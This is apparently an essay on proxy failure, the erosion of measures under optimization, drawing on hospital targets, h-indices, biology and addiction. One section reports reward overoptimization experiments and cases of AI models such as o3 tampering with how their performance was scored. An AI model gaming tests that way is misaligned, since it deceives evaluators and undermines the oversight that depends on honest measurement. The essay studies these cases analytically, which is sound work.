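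Some hospitals gamed the waiting-time targets. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes patients waiting in ambulances outside emergency departments until staff were confident of seeing them in time, because the clock started only when patients came in. But examples of gaming do not show what happened to patients overall.

In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (2009), Steven Kelman and John Friedman tested whether hospitals had met the target by neglecting other work or manipulating the figures. They found large improvements in waiting times and no evidence of the harmful side effects they had predicted. Their hospital-level data could have missed practices that were rare or well hidden.

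Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye compared waiting times with deaths in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, a 2018 working paper. Far more patients left emergency departments just before the four-hour mark than expected without a target. The economists used the size of this spike to estimate how long the same patients would otherwise have stayed, and found that the target shortened their waits by about 20 minutes. The target also distorted medical decisions, since doctors ordered more tests and admitted more patients to hospital wards, which is an expensive way to end a wait within four hours. Yet mortality among the affected patients fell by about 14%.

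Here agents responded to the proxy, partly in ways nobody had intended, and the goal improved. The spike makes the figure less informative, because a patient who leaves after three hours and 58 minutes counts the same as one who leaves after 30 minutes. But none of these studies measured how the correlation between the target and good care changed over time, so they do not show that it eroded. The mortality result is evidence against goal decline.

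A likely reason is that delay itself harms patients. Simon Jones and colleagues estimated in the *Emergency Medicine Journal* in 2022 that one extra death occurred for every 82 patients whose admission to a ward was delayed beyond six to eight hours. Their data were observational, so sicker patients or more crowded hospitals might explain part of this link. If the link is causal, though, any real reduction in waits would do patients some good.

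### Publication counts and the h-index

Universities and funders often judge scientists by how much they publish and how often others cite them. Michael Fire and Carlos Guestrin, in *Over-optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics* (2019), analysed more than 120 million papers to see how these measures had changed. They found many more papers, longer author and reference lists, and more self-citation. They concluded that publication and citation counts had become worse measures of academic success.

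The study's data clearly show inflation, but they don't show erosion because the study had no separate measure of research quality to compare with the counts. Longer author lists may reflect a wish for credit, but also experiments that need more people.

Vladlen Koltun and David Hafner came closer to a direct test in *The h-index Is No Longer an Effective Correlate of Scientific Reputation* (2021). A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. Koltun and Hafner compared h-indices with scientific awards in biology, computer science, economics and physics, and found that the correlation had declined substantially over time. If awards can stand in for the goal, this decline is erosion in the exact sense.

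The cause of the decline is less certain. Koltun and Hafner linked it to changing authorship, especially papers with very many authors, each of whom receives full credit for every citation. An index that divided the credit among coauthors tracked awards much better. Scientists may have joined large teams for reasons other than raising their h-index, so the decline might be an open failure, unrelated to the index's use as a target.

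Awards are also a proxy for good research. Committees may favour famous people or reward work done decades earlier. The study therefore shows that two indicators of scientific merit have become less closely related, not that science itself got worse. It is reasonable to blame the h-index for this change, but not certain that it is the cause.

### Language models and their scores

Experimenters can measure both proxy and goal precisely if they choose the goal themselves. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton did this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Chatbot developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then optimize the chatbot to score highly on it. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores counted as the goal. As proxies, they used smaller reward models trained on data labelled by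 the gold model.

In one set of experiments, a language model wrote *n* answers to a question and the proxy picked the best. As *n* grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues could describe the gold score with the formula

gain in goal = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* is the square root of a standard measure of how far the selected answers depart from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. The peak comes at *d* = α/(2β).

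With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain on the goal peaks when the proxy is used to pick the best of about 1,400 answers. Using it to pick from 22,000, about sixteen times as many, gives a gain only 4% below the peak, a decline that would be hard to notice. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, produced a differently shaped curve that also peaked. Larger reward models reached higher peaks.

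The experiment shows both a weakening link between proxy and goal and a decline in the goal itself, if the result is compared with stopping at the peak. It is the clearest such result among the studies described here, partly because the setup was artificial. The proxy stayed fixed, nobody inspected the answers, and the researchers deliberately continued well past the point where doing so helped.

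METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 had exploited flaws in how tests of its abilities were scored. In one case it was supposed to make a program faster, but instead tampered with how its speed was measured. METR detected such behaviour in about 30% of attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% of attempts at a larger set of mostly software tasks. It attributed the gap to the model being able to see the scoring code in the first set.

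A year later, the problem affected one of METR's best-known measures. A model's time horizon is the time skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR said the figures were not robust, and the range was too wide to give a usable estimate of what the model could do. The proxy therefore failed, though a single model cannot show that the correlation between the measure and ability fell. The result also gives no reason to think that the model's abilities declined.

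### What separates the measures that held

In the favourable cases, the rewarded result was strongly linked to the wider goal. Children who read better can learn more science, and patients who wait less are probably safer. Agents in both cases could raise the score in some ways that did no good, but the most practical way to raise it a lot also served the goal. In Kenya, by contrast, getting one more pupil to sit an exam was worth 25 points whether or not the pupil had learned anything.

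How much agents know about the scoring also seems to matter. The Kenyan exams had a familiar format, and o3 cheated far more often when it could read the scoring code. But a measure can work without secrecy. Staff in English hospitals knew how the four-hour target worked and the stakes were high, yet mortality still fell. A transparent measure may be safe if the easiest responses to it are useful.

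The studies also differed in the amount of optimization. Teachers in the two trials had two years to adapt and their rewards were modest, whereas Gao and colleagues could make a program search through thousands of answers. A bonus that looks harmless after two years might look worse after ten, once teachers have learned which lessons do not affect the bonus.

These explanations draw on a handful of studies whose results were already known, so they are untested hypotheses. The studies also don't provide a failure rate. Researchers who run trials tend to design their measures carefully, which could make proxies look safer than they are, while researchers who study cheating choose settings where they expect to find it. The field evidence suggests that proxy inflation is common and harm to the goal is much less common. Of the field studies that measured the goal separately, only the study of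 Pakistani schools found that rewarding the proxy harmed the goal.

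## Whether the claim is true by definition

A critic could object that the claim about proxies is worded so that it is true whatever happens. If so, evidence from schools and hospitals can't support it, because no evidence could have counted against it. In their reply to the 20 commentaries published with their article, John and colleagues recall a similar fear that "trying to explain everything would end up explaining nothing".

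The objection has three possible targets: the word "imperfect", the proviso about counterforces, and the observer's freedom to decide what a system's goal is.

### What "imperfect" already implies

Suppose a proxy counts as imperfect when the outcome that scores highest on it is not the best outcome for the goal. If *x* is the outcome with the highest proxy score and *G* is the goal, the definition requires that

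*G*(*x*) < max *G*.

Anyone who maximizes the proxy will then miss the best outcome, because that is what the inequality means. No school or brain could be an exception, so studying them could not tell us whether this version of the claim is true.

A weaker definition requires only that the proxy rank some pair of attainable outcomes in the wrong order. Such a proxy can still lead to the best outcome, because both misranked outcomes may be mediocre. Neth therefore had to add balance conditions.

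Neither definition implies that a proxy gets worse with use. For example, if a thermostat's sensor reads 2°C too high and the owner sets it to 20°C, the room settles at 18°C and the owner misses the goal every day. But the reading still rises by one degree whenever the room does, and it may continue to do so for thirty years. An owner who discovers the error can set the dial to 22°C and leave it there.

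The substantive claim is that the agents' response to feedback makes the proxy a worse guide than it was. If *r*₀ is the correlation between proxy and goal before the feedback begins and *r*₁ is the correlation afterwards, erosion means that

*r*₁ < *r*₀.

This compares two measurements, and no definition of "proxy" determines how they will turn out.

Kapeller and colleagues, who study the sociology of science, argued in their commentary that many proxies serve their purpose badly even though no feedback loop is widening the gap between proxy and goal. For example, universities may count public appearances as a sign of their influence on society, and the count may miss what matters. John and colleagues agreed, and introduced the distinction between open and closed failure partly for this reason. A drawback of the distinction is that calling a poor measure an open failure adds little to calling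 it poor. Only closed failure involves the comparison between *r*₀ and *r*₁.

The condition that a system be "sufficiently complex" could also make the claim circular. If it meant "complex enough for the proxy to fail", no counterexample would be possible, because any system whose proxy didn't fail would count as too simple. John and colleagues avoid this by defining complexity as having many causal paths to the proxy that are partly independent of the goal. An investigator can look for such paths before the proxy fails. But they don't say how many paths are enough, so a defender could still dismiss a counterexample as too simple.

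Some erosion does follow from mathematics alone. If scores and performance follow the bell curves in the earlier example, and a college admits only the top tenth of applicants by score, the correlation between the two will be weaker among the admitted students than among all applicants. We can use a theorem like this to learn about a real college once somebody has checked that its applicants fit those curves.

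### The proviso about counterforces

Proposition B is that a pressure exists, and Proposition C is that divergence occurs unless something offsets or contains that pressure. A defender therefore seems able to explain any result.

| Observation | Available explanation |
|---|---|
| Proxy and goal diverge | The pressure met too little resistance |
| They stay together | A counterforce held, or the system was too simple |
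| They have stayed together so far | Agents have not yet found the cheap route |
| Scores inflate but still rank agents correctly | The regulator raised the standard as scores rose |
| They diverge, but the regulator keeps the proxy | Selection on the regulator is slack, or the failure serves a higher-level goal |

Each of these explanations has some basis in what John and colleagues write, and any of them may be right in a particular case. Together, however, they cover almost everything that could happen.

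The psychologist Bruce Burns unintentionally supplied a good test case. In his commentary he considers heuristics, which replace a hard question with an easier one. For example, people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This misleads them when the news covers an event heavily, but the problem does not appear to get worse over the years. Burns also describes a rule for treating heart attack patients that uses at most three yes-or-no questions. He thinks the rule would probably keep working if a hospital required its doctors to use it, because the doctors want much the same thing as the hospital.

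John and colleagues doubted that heuristics fit their framework, because a rule of thumb is not a single score, but they agreed that shared goals help. Their scheme already treats any aim other than raising the proxy as a constraint on the pressure, so a hospital whose doctors never game the rule counts as a case of pressure plus constraint. That description may well be right, but the hospital's success is not evidence for it, because someone who thinks there was never any pressure would expect the same success.

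Biologists have a similar problem. John and colleagues describe "adaptationists" as assuming that a lasting animal signal is reliable unless somebody proves otherwise, while the proxy failure argument assumes a pressure towards dishonesty by default. A signal that has stayed honest for a million years is consistent with both assumptions.

### Laws with exceptions

Many useful laws have a qualification of this kind. Economists say that a higher price reduces sales, other things being equal. Without the qualification this is false, since a shop can raise the price of umbrellas in a wet week and still sell more of them. But if the qualification only means "unless it doesn't", the law would be true whatever happened to sales.

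The philosophers Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed a solution in 1995. Roughly, anyone who excuses an exception must point to a factor that also explains something else. Rain meets this standard because it explains wet streets as well as umbrella sales. Professional pride would meet it if the teachers who refused to drill for a test had also stayed late to help pupils before there was any bonus. If the only sign of their pride is that they didn't drill, citing pride merely restates the refusal it was meant to explain.

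Philosophers also discuss cases where something keeps a disposition from showing. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, even if it survives every fall. Mark Johnston called this "masking" in 1992. By analogy, a measure that has never failed may still be under pressure, with inspections preventing the failure.

The analogy gives Proposition B only limited support. We know that the packed glass is fragile because similar glasses break without the foam. To justify the same inference about a proxy, we would need examples of similar proxies that failed after inspections stopped. If proxies of some type never failed, with or without inspections, we would have no reason to believe they were under hidden pressure.

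### The comparison with "survival of the fittest"

Critics long made a similar complaint about natural selection. If "the fittest" are by definition the organisms that survive, then "survival of the fittest" only means that the survivors survive. Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that scientific theories must be testable, once thought natural selection was untestable but later changed his mind.

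One reply, developed by Susan Mills and John Beatty in 1979, is that fitness is a propensity to survive and reproduce, rather than actual survival and reproduction. If lightning killed one of two identical twins, the survivor would not have been fitter on this view, because both had the same propensity and one was unlucky. Biologists can often estimate the propensity in advance. For example, they might predict that hares with thicker fur will do better in a cold winter, and that prediction could be wrong.

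In his commentary, David Haig observes that we recognize fitness only after the fact, and that past success predicts future success imperfectly. Predictions about particular animals could therefore turn out to be wrong, so they are not true by definition.

Defenders of the argument about proxies can give the same reply. The claim that agents take easy routes would be trivial if an "easy" route just meant the one they ended up taking. But somebody in Hanoi could have worked out how hard it would be to breed a rat before anyone opened a rat farm. If breeding had looked much easier than hunting and nobody had done it, that would have been surprising and would have needed an explanation.

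Unlike fitness, which biologists can measure in any species by counting offspring, the pressure on a teacher, an embryo and a dopamine signal has no common unit, and the unified mechanism has no formal model that might supply one. For now, the general claim is therefore more a guide to building testable claims about particular systems than a single testable law.

### Detecting the pressure before anything fails

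Proposition B needs a sign of pressure other than the divergence it is supposed to explain. With books on a shelf, for example, a kitchen scale placed under them can show that they press down.

One sign is how many hours a teacher needs to gain one test point by teaching and by drilling. An investigator can estimate this, along with how much the school pays for each point. The investigator should expect a shift towards drilling if pay is high and drilling is quick, and a smaller shift if drilling is slow.

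Another is a change in what agents do. The Kenyan teachers held more exam preparation sessions, and English hospitals discharged or admitted many patients just before the four-hour limit. This spike is especially useful evidence because it shows that staff were responding to the target even though mortality fell. John and colleagues wonder whether proxy failure is "something akin to a natural law" that leaves traces even when it is not fully realized, and the spike is the sort of trace they would need.

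An experimenter could also remove a suspected counterforce. If a ministry stopped inspecting a random half of its schools but kept paying for scores, the gap between scores and learning should grow faster in that half. If it didn't, inspection had not been keeping scores in line with learning, and a defender of the argument would have to find another counterforce or give up the claim that there was much pressure.

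The evolutionary biologist Keith Harris suggested a more precise approach for animal signals. His commentary compares three rates of change:

- Δ*p*, how fast choosers change their preference for a signal;
- Δ*s*, how fast signallers invest more in it;
- Δ*m*, how fast an extra unit of the signal becomes cheaper.

Harris thinks costly signals can stay reliable if Δ*p* is much larger than Δ*s*, and Δ*s* is much larger than Δ*m*. If Δ*m* overtakes Δ*s*, he expects even costly signals to inflate and choosers to end up on the proxy treadmill, unless Δ*s* is very low. Inflated signals can persist if preferences change slowly.

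These are expectations about models, and Harris did not measure the rates in any species. But biologists could in principle estimate the rates without first deciding whether a signal has failed. A signal that stayed stable where the rates implied rapid inflation would be evidence against the account. His scheme also separates two explanations of an index signal. Animals may be unable to exaggerate it because each extra unit would still reduce their fitness too much, or because its level is physically fixed. To show that the second explanation is right, biologists would have to find a limit on the signal that doesn't depend on this loss of fitness.

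### Rational addiction

Even a well-measured divergence is a failure only relative to a goal, so an observer can sometimes remove the failure by attributing a different goal to the system. On John and colleagues' reading, Becker and Murphy's theory of addiction does this by treating whatever addicts choose as what they want.

Becker and Murphy described addicts as people who plan ahead, knowing that taking a drug now will make them want more of it later, and who choose the amount that gives them the most satisfaction over their lives.

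The theory makes predictions, so it is more than a definition of what addicts want. For example, it predicts that addicts who expect a price rise next year will cut down now. The economists Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi reported in 2001 that American smokers did cut down after states passed a tax increase but before it took effect.

However, Gruber and Kőszegi argued that people who look ahead but repeatedly fail to carry out their plans to quit would also respond to future prices. Sales figures therefore fit both accounts and cannot alone settle which goal to attribute to smokers. The choice affects how cigarettes should be taxed. On Becker and Murphy's account, a tax should reflect only the harm smokers do to others, while on Gruber and Kőszegi's it should also reflect the harm they do to their future selves.

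Other behaviour can help identify a person's goal. Someone who pays for a course to stop smoking and lights a cigarette on the way home has made two conflicting choices. If preference is nothing more than choice, we can't tell which one reflects the smoker's goal. Ainslie proposes that a goal must outlast temporary preferences, so we can find out by asking the smoker again next week and next month.

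An observer can also make behaviour count as proxy failure by choosing a different goal. If the goal of all behaviour is reproduction, every couple that uses contraception is a case of proxy failure, even if they are happy with the result. Ainslie uses birth control to illustrate how welfare and reproductive success can diverge.

### One set of facts, two goals

The same ambiguity arises well beyond addiction.

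| Facts | Failure if the goal is | Success if the goal is |
|---|---|---|
| A dieter drinks a soda with artificial sweetener | Finding energy-rich food | Sweetness without the calories |
| A peahen picks a male with a long train | Healthy offspring | Sons that will attract mates |
| A newborn marsupial with oversized forearms wins a teat | The mother's: raising the healthiest young | The newborn's: surviving |
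| Researchers use a convenient but poorly validated psychological test | Measuring the trait accurately | Publishing a paper |

The clearest case is the sweetener aspartame. Taste receptors for sweetness help animals recognize sugar, which is rich in energy. Aspartame binds to the same receptors and tastes about 200 times as sweet as sugar, so sweetness no longer tracks energy. This is why people on a diet buy it. John and colleagues call this "proxy appropriation", in which a failure at one level of a system serves a goal at a higher level.

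Competition complicates the marsupial case. An observer in 1920 saw 18 newborn Virginia opossums reach a pouch and compete for 13 teats. Speed may indicate health, but a weaker newborn can win by putting its energy into its forelimbs. Each winner achieves its own "goal", but John and colleagues argue that all the newborns could halve the size of their forelimbs without changing who wins, and would save energy. They also speculate that strong forelimbs may have limited what marsupials could later evolve into, since there are no marsupial whales or bats.

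The ecologist Peter Nonacs objected that a peahen's true goal is to maximize the fitness of her offspring, which itself depends on the proxy, because sons with long trains are fit if other hens like long trains. John and colleagues call this perspective "completely valid", but ask readers to imagine a second population on another island, where a predator catches any male with an above-average train. Other things being equal, these birds would waste less energy on display and have greater average fitness. If the goal is average fitness, the long train is therefore still a proxy failure.

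In the same reply they concede that anyone can always find a goal by which a system has not failed. A statement about failure can still be informative, provided the observer says which goal is meant and does not switch goals to get the desired answer. Similarly, a passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and both can be measured.

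### Is there a correct goal?

Several commentators wanted a firmer rule for identifying goals. Jonathan Bartlett, a theoretical biologist, focused on teleonomy, the practice of describing a system as if it had a purpose without deciding whether the purpose is really there. He warned that without a clear method, an investigator can assign whatever purpose suits the case. He recommended a criterion by the philosophers Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich. In his summary, a process is directed at a goal if the system must expend energy to achieve the goal and achieving it helps maintain the organization that keeps the system going.

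Keeping a constant body temperature would easily meet this criterion, since a mammal burns food to stay warm and dies if it gets too cold. The criterion is harder to apply to a colonial government that wants fewer rats, because the government can survive with plenty of them. The criterion is therefore more useful for organisms than for institutions.

John and colleagues did not address this criterion and responded mainly to Bartlett's complaint that they relied too heavily on selection. He had objected to their comparison of natural selection with the choice of an action, because a person can choose something for its future benefit and natural selection cannot. They answered that they had claimed only a "functional equivalence", meaning that both processes favour some alternatives over others, and that this is enough for proxies to fail in both. Their answer is reasonable as an account of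 the mechanism, but an investigator cannot use it to identify a goal.

The philosopher Tuomas Pernu had nearly the opposite concern. He thought words such as "goal" and "agent" were too human for a general theory, and wanted to replace them with the vocabulary of adaptive control, the branch of engineering that deals with controllers in uncertain or changing conditions. On his account, proxy failure involves two adaptive systems, each adjusting to the other. He pointed out that an addict's dopamine system is succeeding by its own standard. He would decide which system is in control by looking at the larger system that contains both.

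John and colleagues welcomed the parallel with engineering but gave two reasons to doubt that it removes the problem. A controller has a target state, which they regard as a goal under another name. They also argued that the larger system isn't always the right one to judge by. A market contains its customers, and it may reward firms for selling them addictive products. If we judged by the market's tendency to raise profits, we would find no failure, but the customers might reasonably disagree. This counterexample seems decisive against always choosing the larger system, though control theory could still help once somebody has specified the target.

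### Goals that nobody can translate into a measure

The social psychologist José-Miguel Fernández-Dols thinks the problem is often the goal itself. He accepts that the framework may suit goals with clear tests, such as establishing that someone has died, but argues that no single standard can capture an abstract idea such as justice, liberty or safety. In his view, Hanoi's real goal was to build an ideal France in Asia, and counting rats could not have achieved that, however well the city did it. He adds that institutions can survive for centuries on an illusion of success, citing mafiosi who sincerely observe Catholic rites without becoming any holier.

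If he is right, the claim about proxies has a problem other than being trivially true. When a goal has no definite content, there may be no fact about whether the proxy has diverged from it.

John and colleagues agree that people often use proxies to legitimize existing power, and that some goals, such as a French Vietnam, should be abandoned. But they think he goes "decidedly too far" in blaming goals rather than proxies. A society can use an imperfect measure to get closer to justice even if it never fully achieves it.

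Their answer is persuasive in many cases because people can agree on examples without agreeing on a definition. Suppose a police force rewards officers for convictions, and officers begin to frame innocent people. People who think of justice as deterrence and people who think of it as fairness can both call this a change for the worse. Where their judgements conflict, as they might over longer sentences for the guilty, anyone who claims that the system has failed has to specify which idea of justice they are using.

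A goal can also disappear when the proxy replaces it. Ainslie writes that a proxy may "turn into a goal in its own right", as money does for some people. If a university came to want only citations, they could no longer fail as a proxy, because the university would have no other goal for them to measure. John and colleagues doubt that science has reached this stage, because so many scientists still complain about its metrics. The complaints support this doubt, since people who had entirely given up the old goal would have no reason to make them.

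### A test for empty and substantive versions

Biology and stated aims can both fix a goal before anyone knows how the proxy will perform. Sweet taste helped animals find energy-rich food long before chemists made aspartame, and officials in Hanoi wanted fewer rats before they offered a bounty. A version of the claim has content if its supporter can settle the following in advance:

1. whose goal is at stake, and how to measure it separately from the proxy;
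2. which routes raise the proxy without serving the goal, and roughly what they cost;
3. which counterforces are present, on evidence other than the proxy's success;
4. how large a divergence to expect, by when, and compared with what.

If no result would then count as a mistake, the claim is empty.

| Version of the claim | Could evidence refute it? |
|---|---|
| Maximizing a proxy misses the best outcome when the two have different best outcomes | No, it follows from the words |
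| Proxy and goal diverge unless something prevents it | Only if the supporter lists in advance what could prevent it |
| Feedback with consequences makes agents shift towards cheap proxy-only routes | Yes, by pricing the routes and watching what agents do |
| Bonuses will widen the gap between test scores and learning within two years where drilling is easy | Yes, by measuring both |

An experimenter could test the last version with 200 schools, randomly choosing half of them to receive bonuses for test scores. Half of each group would use a test with a familiar format, which is easy to drill for, and the other half would use a test whose format changes every year. All pupils would also take a separate exam that carried no reward. The experimenter would then measure how much faster scores rise on the main test than on the separate exam.

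| | Familiar format | Changing format |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus | Gap grows most | Gap grows little |
| No bonus | Gap grows little | Gap grows little |

If the gap grew equally in all four groups, the bonus would not be the cause. If the gap stayed small in every group, but teachers with both a bonus and a familiar test spent many more hours drilling, the pressure would be real and something would have contained it. If those teachers didn't change their lessons, and a survey before the trial had found nothing else to restrain them, Proposition B would be wrong about these schools. A defender could still suggest a counterforce the survey had missed, but would then have to predict where else it should protect a measure and test that prediction.
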